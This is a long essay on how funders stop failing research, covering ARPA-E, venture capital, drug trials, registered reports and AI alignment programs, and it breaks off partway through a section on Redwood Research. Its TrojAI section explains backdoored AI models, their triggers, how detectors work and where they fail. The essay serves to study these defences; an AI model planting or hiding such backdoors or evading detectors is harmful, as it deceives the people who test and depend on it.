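ARPA-E takes risks when it chooses projects. Outside experts score the proposals, but a program manager decides which ones to recommend. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that about half of the funded projects had scores too low to win on ranking alone, and that managers favored proposals on which the experts disagreed. The low-scoring projects did about as well as the rest on short-term measures. (Kearney invests for a venture firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.)

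Once a project begins, its manager reviews it every quarter and can change its milestones, budget or length, or recommend ending it. The manager also rates it green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, or red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover.

ARPA-E seldom ended a project early. Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* (2014) reports that the agency had terminated 18 of 362 projects, or 5%, by early 2014, but that many of the others had changed their objectives. Some of the 362 were still running and could have been terminated later. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives a later figure of 25 terminations among 440 completed projects, but elsewhere counts only 234 projects as complete by the end of 2015. If all 25 were among those 234, the rate would be nearly 11%.

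Many of those projects had been in trouble. About 39% had at least one red quarter, so ARPA-E must have continued most of the projects that its own managers had rated red. The National Academies show how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
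| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter. Some were red for several quarters in a row but improved before reaching their planned end. A strict rule, such as ending any project after two red quarters, would have stopped some of these. The National Academies point out that a team can fall behind for reasons unrelated to its idea, such as a lead researcher's illness.

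But a project could go from red to yellow because its target had changed, even if the technology had not improved. When a team missed a milestone, the manager often discussed making the target easier, moving the date or dropping the milestone. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the manager who approved the change also gave the next rating. The agency did not systematically record why it changed milestones, so the National Academies could not tell how often ratings improved for this reason. The table also overstates how common recovery was, because projects that ended on red had no next quarter to count.

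*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) analyzed the agency's changes to project budgets and timelines. Managers made these changes often, and more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Managers may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted good work. Although managers watched projects closely, their changes on average extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to their budgets, compared with an average award of $2.3 million.

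About 70% of projects got a new program manager partway through, and the National Academies found no link between a change of manager and early termination. This is surprising because a new manager has no earlier choice to defend and might be expected to stop more projects, as Jacob Schwartz did at DARPA in the late 1980s. But the study included only 25 terminations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

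None of these studies followed the ideas that ARPA-E dropped to see whether they worked elsewhere, so its rate of wrongful stops is unknown.

### Venture investors who keep paying

One well-known cause of escalation of commitment, or continuing to back a failing project, is that people do not like to admit they chose badly. Venture firms should be good at resisting it because they invest in stages, profit only if companies succeed, and usually need a committee to approve each new payment.

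Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, closely examined how venture firms decide whether to stop funding a company, and analyzed data on US investments between 1989 and 2004. A firm learns more about a company with each round it takes part in, so if companies that reach later rounds become less likely to succeed, the firm should become more willing to stop. Guler found that firms became less likely to stop over successive rounds, even though expected returns fell.

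Guler attributes this partly to politics inside venture firms, and partly to pressure from co-investors and from the institutions whose money the firms invest. A committee may correct one partner's attachment to a company, but partners can also use it to trade favors. Investors expect one another to keep supporting a struggling company, and a firm that stops may not hear about the next good deal. Some contracts also take away rights or shares from an investor who skips a funding round.

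Falling success rates don't prove that the decisions were bad, however. An investor who has already spent a lot should compare only the next payment with what it might bring. Continuing with a company that is less likely to succeed than it was a year ago can make sense if the next round is small and the possible return is large. Guler's result is more persuasive because later rounds are often larger, but nobody can say how many of these decisions were mistakes without knowing the expected return on each payment.

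In a separate chapter, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler found that a venture firm's experience and its distance from a company helped explain how it treated unsuccessful companies, but not how it treated successful ones. She suggests that signs of success are fairly easy to read, while signs of failure are ambiguous. Her later article, *Pulling the Plug* (2018), treats the ability to end failing projects as a distinct skill and finds that firms differ in it.

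In *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, a European study, Devigne, Manigart and Wright tested whether distance helps investors stop failing projects. They followed the investments of 1,060 venture firms in 684 technology companies from seven countries until 2011. The companies had raised their first venture money between 1994 and 2004. The researchers used Guler's method on 3,445 investment decisions and found the same pattern overall, but it was clear only among domestic investors, whose chances of success and of stopping both fell as they took part in more rounds.

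The difference was clearest when investors in the same company disagreed. If one investor stopped and a domestic firm carried on, the company ended unsuccessfully 50% of the time. This fell to 36% when the firm that carried on was investing from abroad, and 30% when it was a foreign firm with a local office. Devigne and colleagues think foreign investors are less attached to the founders and less worried about their standing in the local business community. A foreign firm's local office faces more of that pressure, but managers from abroad usually sit on the committee that approves its payments.

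The researchers did not observe those committees, and the foreign investors differed from domestic ones in other ways. The typical domestic firm had previously invested in four companies, compared with 17 for firms investing from abroad and 78 for foreign firms with local offices. The statistical analysis adjusts for some kinds of experience, but probably not for everything that experienced investors do well. Foreign firms also preferred slightly more mature companies, though the results were similar when the researchers looked only at firms that joined in the first round.

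Foreign and domestic firms did not differ significantly in how their rate of stopping changed as the rounds went on. But the companies that foreign firms stayed with became more likely to succeed, while those that domestic firms stayed with became less likely to. Foreign firms may have been better at choosing which companies to drop, or they may have chosen better companies to begin with. The study also had no data on returns, so it inferred success from what became of each company. If a company went 1,888 days without a new round or a sale, the study assumed that its investors had given up.

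Another warning sign is a funding round in which no new investor takes part. Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Inside Rounds and VC Returns*, describes evidence that these rounds lead to more failures, fewer public share offerings and lower returns. The existing investors may be escalating their commitment to a failing company, or they may have had to fund it themselves because every outsider had turned it down. In either case, a new investor's willingness to risk money is useful information about a project.

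### Drug companies with only one candidate

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) has the clearest measurements of projects that went on too long. It follows 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety. Phase II trials also look for signs that a drug works, and Phase III trials are much larger. In an earlier study, the average cost was $23.5 million for a Phase II trial and $86.3 million for a Phase III trial.

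The large companies in the sample had drugs on the market or nearly there, and usually several candidates in development. The small ones had no product and often only one or two candidates. Guedj and Scharfstein describe the decision to start a Phase II trial with a short formula. A small company's managers will go ahead if:

p × X − I + b ≥ A

Here p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, A is what the company could get by giving up the drug now, and b is what the managers personally gain by continuing. Suppose X is $100 million, I is $24 million and A is zero. Shareholders would want the trial only if p were at least 24%. If continuing is worth $10 million to the managers, perhaps because they would otherwise lose their jobs, they would continue with p as low as 14%. Guedj and Scharfstein add that b could also represent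 over-optimism.

The managers of one project at a large company may feel the same way, but a more senior person usually decides which of several drugs to continue. That person has less reason to favor any one of them.

| | Large companies | Small companies with under $30 million in cash | Small companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
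| Of those, reached Phase III within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Small companies as a group took 61% of their candidates into Phase II, but only 14% of those reached Phase III. The difference came mainly from cash-rich companies, which took three quarters of their candidates into Phase II and then got only one of 31 into Phase III. Companies short of money behaved much more like the large ones. They might have had to persuade somebody outside the company to pay for a Phase II trial.

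Small companies' candidates were not noticeably more novel than large companies' candidates, and the drugs they eventually sold earned less, so small companies do not seem to have been taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. First-year sales averaged $12.7 million for small companies' drugs and $99.7 million for large companies', though the small companies' average comes from only seven products.

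A shortage of money for Phase III is harder to rule out. A company with $40 million in the bank counts as rich in this study, yet it could not afford an average Phase III trial alone. This could explain part of the gap in the last row of the table, but not why small companies' drugs did worse in Phase II trials, where tumors shrank in about 6% of patients, compared with 12% in large companies' trials.

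The large companies did not seem to lose good drugs by stopping more candidates after Phase I. About 16% of all their candidates reached Phase III, compared with 8% for small companies. They may have started with better candidates, so this is only weak evidence that they stopped few candidates they should have kept.

Guedj and Scharfstein excluded 65 drug candidates from private companies, many of which probably had venture investors. They thought those investors could refuse to pay for a weak drug, but might also push it into the next trial so that they could sell shares to the public.

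### Keeping the researcher and dropping the approach

Manso's model does not require a funder to keep paying for a method that has failed. In the example above, the researcher abandons the untried method after one failure, and the funder keeps the researcher. The Hughes institute also supports people and lets them drop projects. Most of the conflict between the studies of tolerance and the studies of escalation disappears once we separate support for the researcher from support for the approach.

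A large drug company can end a trial and move the scientists to another drug, but a company with only one drug may go out of business if it ends the trial. DARPA's later speech groups were closer to the large company, since they could switch methods and keep their contracts.

This also helps explain why money and freedom seem to have helped Hughes scientists but not the small drug companies. A Hughes scientist with a failing project could use the money for something else, while the managers of a small company had much less choice. The studies also measure different things. Azoulay and colleagues were mostly interested in exceptional successes, but Guedj and Scharfstein counted how many drugs failed in later trials. A funder who supports very risky research could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

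Venture firms own shares in many companies, so losing one should not threaten anyone's job, yet they still seem to keep funding failing ones. Guler attributes this to the risk of losing other investors' goodwill by stopping. Having a portfolio helps only if stopping does not hurt the decision-maker in some other way.

Funders still face a tradeoff over how long to wait before stopping a project. In the example above, one failure proves a method is useless, but real research seldom gives such a clear answer. Suppose a sound method succeeds on any one attempt 60% of the time, and an unsound one never does. A funder who stops after the first failure will wrongly drop 40% of the sound methods. Waiting for three failures in a row reduces that to about 6% (0.4³), but the funder then pays for three attempts at every unsound method instead of one. A funder can't determine from Manso's model or the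 venture capital data how many failures to allow in a new field, because that depends on how reliable the tests are and how much a success would be worth.

The two aims also require funders to promise researchers different things. Researchers will take risks only if they believe that an early failure will not end their funding, and a funder that can end it every quarter will find it hard to convince them. ARPA-E tried to combine the two aims by accepting risky projects and then monitoring them closely. Goldstein and Kearney think that this combination can make public research money more productive, but they had no similar agency to compare ARPA-E with. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, including Goldstein and Kearney, later recommended this style of funding for research with a definite mission, on early-stage technologies that existing institutions serve poorly. They do not recommend it for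 all science.

The evidence on bringing in outsiders is mixed. Foreign venture investors seemed to choose better which companies to keep funding, and rounds without a new investor went badly. But almost two thirds of the small drug companies' candidates had an alliance with another firm, usually a large drug company, and they advanced to Phase II about as often as candidates without one. The alliance partner had often agreed to pay for development in return for the right to sell the drug, so it was already committed too. An outsider probably helps most when it has not yet invested and loses nothing by saying no.

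### Getting failures published

A funder can be good at stopping failing projects without telling anyone why they failed. Guedj and Scharfstein could not find clinical results for some of the Phase II trials in their sample, because the companies had not finished the trials or had never published a summary. Other researchers have measured how often failures are made public and what happens when the rules change.

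In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

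The US government opened a public registry of clinical trials in 2000. Researchers who register a trial have to name its main outcome in advance, so if the drug does not reduce deaths, they can't present the trial as a successful study of blood pressure. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose the main outcome afterward, the success rate could have stayed close to its old level.

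The study only compares trials before and after registration, and ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved a great deal, which makes it harder to show that a new drug adds any benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, placebo use and industry funding, and neither accounted for the drop. Registration probably caused some of the decline, but this comparison can't measure how much.

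Registration does not oblige a journal to publish a disappointing result. A registered report goes further, because the journal decides before anyone knows the result:

1. The researchers send the journal their question, methods and plan of analysis.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the researchers revise it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
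4. The researchers carry out the study, and reviewers check that they followed the plan.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

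Some arithmetic shows why 96% is too high to be a full record of what psychologists tried. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, a common target in psychology, and a 5% chance of finding one that does not. If a share T of all hypotheses are true, the share of positive results should be:

0.8 × T + 0.05 × (1 − T)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. A positive rate of 44% is much easier to believe, since it requires about 52% of the hypotheses to be true.

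Registered reports differ from ordinary papers in other ways. More than half of the 71 reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original study. But only about half of the remaining reports supported their first hypothesis, so the replications explain little of the gap. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a negative result, since it protects them from wasted work, but that alone seems unlikely to account for a gap of 52 percentage points.

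The format works best when researchers can set a plan and keep to it, so it suits a final test of a finished method better than the exploratory work before it, when a team may change its approach every few months. A journal could not have made such a promise for many ARPA-E projects, because their goals were still changing.

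## Alignment research on government money

In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) dropped an £18 million award for AI safety research while it was still choosing who would get it. Parliament created ARIA to fund ambitious research that would probably not happen otherwise. Its program directors have much the same freedom as DARPA's program managers to pick projects and change course. The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer.

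### A proof before deployment

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argues that the usual ways of checking an AI model can reveal a danger but give little confidence that there is none, because testers can try only a small share of what users might do. He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system run a power grid, for example, only after a proof that it was safe enough. It would work roughly like this:

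1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid. They also define harm and set a limit on how likely it may be. Other people audit all of this.
2. A powerful AI model, kept in a secure facility, is used to train a controller for the grid.
3. AI searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit from every starting condition the model allows.
4. A program simple enough for people to verify checks the proof. If the proof holds, the controller can go into use.

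One of Dalrymple's sample limits, put into words, is:

P(the controller's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

A blackout that would have happened anyway does not count against the controller. Supporting the same limit with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent trials without any harm, and the result would cover only conditions like those in the trials. A proof could cover untested conditions, but only if the model of the grid was right, so Dalrymple also wanted software to watch for signs that the real grid was departing from the model.

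He divided the program into three technical areas and gave each a common objection to disprove.

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling (first called "scaffolding") | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software in which experts write models and safety limits, with a proof checker | Kept it and added money |
| Machine learning | A system trained to meet such a limit could not compete | A controller with proven limits that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Canceled it in 2025 |
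| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organization using one in its real operations | Canceled the second phase in 2026 and moved to cybersecurity |

ARIA began with theory, the mathematical part of the tooling area, for which *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects. Nine teams were starting work on practical applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

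For the machine-learning area, ARIA instead wanted a single non-profit to do all the work. That work could make AI safer but could also help people misuse it, so the organization needed excellent security and a board that would put the public interest first when deciding what to release. Under the first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months planning such an organization. ARIA warned that it might then fund none of them.

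The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened the £18 million competition on June 25, with a deadline of October 1. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning. The winner would report against technical milestones and send ARIA "light touch" quarterly updates until the end of 2027.

The call also asked applicants to choose a measure of progress for each technical objective and test how well existing tools did on it. They then had to predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. ARIA was therefore already asking whether the winner would achieve anything that AI companies would not achieve anyway.

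### How ARIA came to cancel the award

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests the length of tasks AI models can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce.

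He mentioned to ARIA's chief technology officer and to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, that he would probably end up choosing no one. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the process so close to the application deadline, but he quickly agreed. They called ARIA's chief executive, who said, "Great, let's do it." (The interview does not date these conversations.)

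ARIA later canceled a second competition. It had planned to choose two to four of the application areas in July 2026 and pay for full products or real-world trials. An undated notice on the program's page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports the cancellation. The notice must date from 2026, because it places the first cancellation "late last year". The existing application projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built models of how those chains operate.

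In the notice, ARIA gave another reason for this second decision. Safeguarded AI was based on the assumption that companies might not make the most dangerous AI models openly available, in which case a secure facility could use them to make safer products for everyone else. ARIA wrote that the pace of progress had proved this assumption wrong.

Dalrymple moved to an advisory role and Ammann took over. Her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. It also gives up on another of Dalrymple's hopes, that governments and companies would soon agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security. (Ammann also renumbered the areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in documents from 2025 and applications in those from May 2026 onward.)

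### Whether ARIA was right to stop

This was early termination. ARIA acted before spending any of the £18 million and candidly explained its decision in public within about two months of the deadline, which DARPA never did for Strategic Computing. But ARIA stopped because of faster progress at AI companies, not because the approach had failed a test. Nobody had tried to train a controller that was both provably safe and better than its rivals, so the objection that provably safe controllers can't be competitive remains unanswered.

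The decision rested on a forecast that looks more accurate for some of the work than for the rest. AI models have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. In May 2026 ARIA cited a test in which ordinary language models, given only a formal description of what a program should do, wrote the program and proved it correct in 27 to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. These results are weaker evidence about the other objectives, such as building a trustworthy model of a power grid or training a controller whose behavior is easy to prove things about.

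Progress at companies also could not replace the organization ARIA had wanted to create. The award was meant partly to put a dangerous technology under a board with no duty to shareholders. If companies develop the same abilities, they will decide what to release. ARIA does not discuss this loss in its interview.

It does not discuss the quality of the applications either. A weak field would also have led to no award, and outsiders cannot tell whether that played a part. ARIA had asked applicants for baselines and two-year forecasts. These would have been useful to other funders even without a winner, but neither the interview nor the later notices include any.

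ARIA found it unusually easy to stop. No winner had hired staff, and Dalrymple could spend the money elsewhere in his own program, so he did not have to admit defeat or give up part of his budget. A year later, the same decision might have closed a new institute that had one main funder, and its researchers would have had the same reasons to resist as the managers of a drug company with a single product. Even so, Dalrymple needed somebody less involved in the selection to suggest stopping. Much of the loss fell on the applicants, who had spent months on plans and on finding other funders.

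### Eight-week targets

The replacement competition has much tighter accountability. In its cybersecurity call of May 20, 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA offered £20 million to find out whether AI can make it practical to prove important software secure. Such proofs have been very laborious. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

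Each team works in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building a piece of software and verifying it against a stated security requirement. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to try to break the software and write a report. In the last week the team studies the report and agrees on a new target with ARIA. By late 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects worth £22 million. They must finish by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles.

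The red team makes it hard for a team to report a false pass, because a successful attack comes with the evidence needed to repeat it. The weak point is that ARIA's teams will choose new targets with their funder every two months. As with ARPA-E's changing milestones, a team could look successful only because its goals were easy. The red team's reports go to the teams and to ARIA. ARIA has a good reason not to publish a working attack right away, but other researchers will learn little from the failures unless it releases the reports later.

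Much of this work protects software from attackers who use AI. This is not alignment research in the usual sense, although the projects include ways to contain AI agents. ARIA responded quickly to new evidence, so less of its money now goes toward the problem it started with.

### TrojAI's withheld models

The US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a program that did test its methods. TrojAI, which began in 2020, studied "trojans", hidden behaviors that someone plants in an AI model. The model works normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger. This matters for alignment because a model that behaves well in every ordinary test may still behave badly later. Researchers outside the program have trained language models with hidden behaviors that survived standard safety training.

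*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's aims and results. At first IARPA wanted software that could detect trojans in finished models. In 2022 it extended the program to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans without damaging the rest of the model.

TrojAI used a version of the shared tests that DARPA had developed for speech recognition. NIST, which had also scored the speech systems, ran it in rounds:

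1. NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with trojans, and published some for the teams to practice on.
2. Each team built a detector and sent the software to NIST.
3. NIST ran it on models the team had never seen, using machines with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard.
4. After the round, IARPA had the testers analyze which methods had worked and under what conditions.

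Because NIST kept the test models, a team could not examine them by hand and present its own findings as the software's. Outside researchers could enter too. NIST made 19,264 models for 27 sets, starting with image recognition in 2020 and reaching large language models in 2024.

The usual score was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen model with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

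Two approaches did best. One looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, which was fast and worked well on small models but much less well on large ones. The other reconstructed the trigger by working backward from the model. It needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful, especially on larger models.

### What TrojAI could not do

In the April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all got perfect scores. But there were only 12 test models, and NIST had included a trojan only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later gathered 12 models with less reliable trojans, which NIST had made but left out of the round, and ran the same four detectors on them. Their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to what guessing would get.

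In an earlier round on smaller models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on the weaker trojans, too little to serve as a warning. If the testers had stopped at the leaderboard, readers could have concluded that trojan detection was nearly solved for language models.

Reese and colleagues also report several broader failures:

- Detectors that worked on one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, and adapting them took a lot of work.
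- Models sometimes learned faulty shortcuts that behaved like trojans though nobody had planted them, which made it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary flaw.
- Teams could weaken a trojan, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.
- For today's largest language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The largest model in the tests had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

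Some of the failures are documented in enough detail to be useful. One tool was meant to turn a reconstructed trigger into a picture a person could recognize. In an outside competition, 100 people each tried to identify its pictures from eight options, so random guesses would be right about 12% of the time. They recognized a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but an apple only 3%. The report gives the results for all 12 triggers disclosed to competitors in advance, and explains that the developers designed the tool mainly for a different kind of trigger from those it handled worst.

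TrojAI therefore produced an honest negative result, much fuller than ARIA's. The main author, Kristopher Reese, managed the program and had some reason to make it look good. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that the program's data "really seems to be a standard" for research on such attacks. The final report repeats that view but admits that outside researchers were less involved than the program's managers had hoped. Reese also had a reason to stress unsolved problems, which support the case for more funding, but the scores on the weaker trojans don't depend on his opinion.

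There is less evidence about early termination. The rounds showed which methods were falling behind, and teams could change their approach between rounds, as the speech researchers had. But IARPA extended the program, and the program history in the final report does not mention IARPA ending any team's work because of a low score.

TrojAI's testers also had an advantage that most alignment researchers lack, because they had planted the trojans themselves and knew which models contained them. Nobody has a comparable record for harmful goals that a model might pick up by accident in training, so a detector could do very well on planted behavior and still miss those goals.

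### The Alignment Project's first 60 grants

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, spreads its money much more widely. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and ARIA.

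AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. Fewer than 8% of all applicants succeeded, compared with about 59% of those shortlisted. The average grant was at most £450,000, and probably less because AISI planned another round.

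AISI is funding 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics, so the program can succeed even if many of them fail. Unlike ARIA, it also doesn't depend on one new organization. But 60 small projects are harder to follow closely than one large one, and there is no common test to rank them. Some of the companies paying for the grants also sell the models that the research might show to be unsafe. AISI does not explain in the announcement what part, if any, these companies play in choosing projects.

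The announcement covers selection in some detail but does not mention milestones, progress reviews, grounds for ending a grant or a duty to publish results. AISI may put such terms in its agreements with individual grantees, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement what would lead it to stop funding a project.

This matters for projects like the one led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, which is studying a training method designed to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. The team plans to test the method at a meaningful scale and find out whether better prediction lets developers steer a model toward safer behavior. If it does not, other researchers would benefit from knowing, but the announcement does not specify whether the team would have to tell them.

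## Alignment research on donors' money

Private donors were paying for alignment research years before AISI or ARIA existed. They often give general support, which an organization may spend as it sees fit. A donor who dislikes the results rarely has to cancel a grant, because they can let it run out and choose not to renew it.

Nobody keeps complete accounts of this money. A researcher who compiled a list of 323 events in AI safety in 2026 found 79 grants worth $764 million, about $415 million of it from philanthropic donors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave 77% of the $415 million.

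These figures are rough. The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, and included training programs and policy work as well as alignment research. Open Philanthropy's individual grants on the list add up to $177 million, or 43% of the philanthropic money, but its yearly totals add up to about $305 million, or about 56%.

The danger of relying on so few people was clear early. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a guide for donors, warned against letting the field's vitality depend on one person, "even if that person is awesome".

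Donors also tend to judge applications informally. The head of one AI policy group looked at the five largest institutional donors and concluded that they assess most policy grants without written criteria. The group head had a grievance, having received about $2 million for the group without learning what its donors expected in return, but had sent the donors a draft and reported that none of their corrections affected the main point.

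The same critic had earlier helped to award public grants for homelessness services. A program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the results were public. Alignment research produces nothing as easy to count as apartments, so donors almost have to rely on judgment. But if researchers don't know what a donor hoped to see, they can't tell whether they will lose the next grant by admitting a failure.

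### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organizations in the field. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, the founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. One founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

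In 2017 MIRI began a new program alongside its mathematical work. Developers train today's AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. These models work, but nobody fully understands how. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI, one that people could understand and direct from the start. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the program in general terms. The staff built software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They wanted "deconfusion", their term for becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

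MIRI also announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it decided to release them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, worried that a good theory of alignment might also help others build dangerous AI sooner. He said MIRI could not tell in advance whether a discovery would be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something similar would be safe. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning. Soares added that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and that writing papers took time.

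Soares acknowledged that MIRI would get less criticism from outsiders and that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. They would have found it hard anyway, since by his account the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Four days later MIRI announced a fundraiser, in which 345 people gave $946,981, according to MIRI (2018). That was well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million.

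In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research program to "die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that it had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow given how soon they expected very capable AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the program, and others moved to new projects.

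Soares did not know why it had failed. He gave three possible causes: MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. These have very different implications for anyone thinking of trying something similar. As an invented example, suppose another funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is sound. A program based on an unsound theory always fails, and one based on a sound theory still fails 70% of the time because the work is so difficult. Once the funder hears that the program failed, the chance that the theory is sound becomes:

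0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.15

The news lowers the funder's estimate only from 20% to 15%. Proof that the theory was wrong would lower it to zero, while evidence that MIRI had only made mistakes in its software might leave it at 20%. Outside researchers could have helped work out which had happened, but they would have needed to see the designs, the programs and where the staff got stuck. Neither the 2020 update nor the 2024 update describes these.

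So MIRI's announcement was unusually candid but was not an honest negative result, because other researchers could not use it. The secrecy may still have been justified if the designs really could have sped up dangerous AI. It is hard to judge that from outside too, since the evidence is in the same unpublished work. (MIRI did publish some of its other research in these years, including mathematical work on how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right.)

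The donors do not seem to have forced MIRI to stop. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy (about 69% of the total), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. According to a summary of the announcement, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, the funding situation was "good" and MIRI would not hold a fundraiser that winter.

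MIRI made a larger change in 2023, which it explained in the 2024 update. It now gives policy and communications priority over research, and wants governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. In the update, one staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was what MIRI did best.

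Like the cancellation of ARIA's award, this decision rested partly on a forecast of how fast AI companies would move. MIRI thought there was too little time for alignment research to succeed, but it did not claim to have shown that such research could not work, and it kept some of it going.

### Redwood's second look at its classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, received $10 million from Open Philanthropy that year, when it had little to be judged on except its founders' reputations. One of its first projects tested adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood hoped the method could eventually make AI reliable enough for situations where a single failure would be catastrophic.

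Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Their system had to continue a story without injuring anyone in it:

1. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth.
2. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence described or implied an injury.
3. If the estimate was above a strict cutoff, the system threw the sentence away and asked for another.

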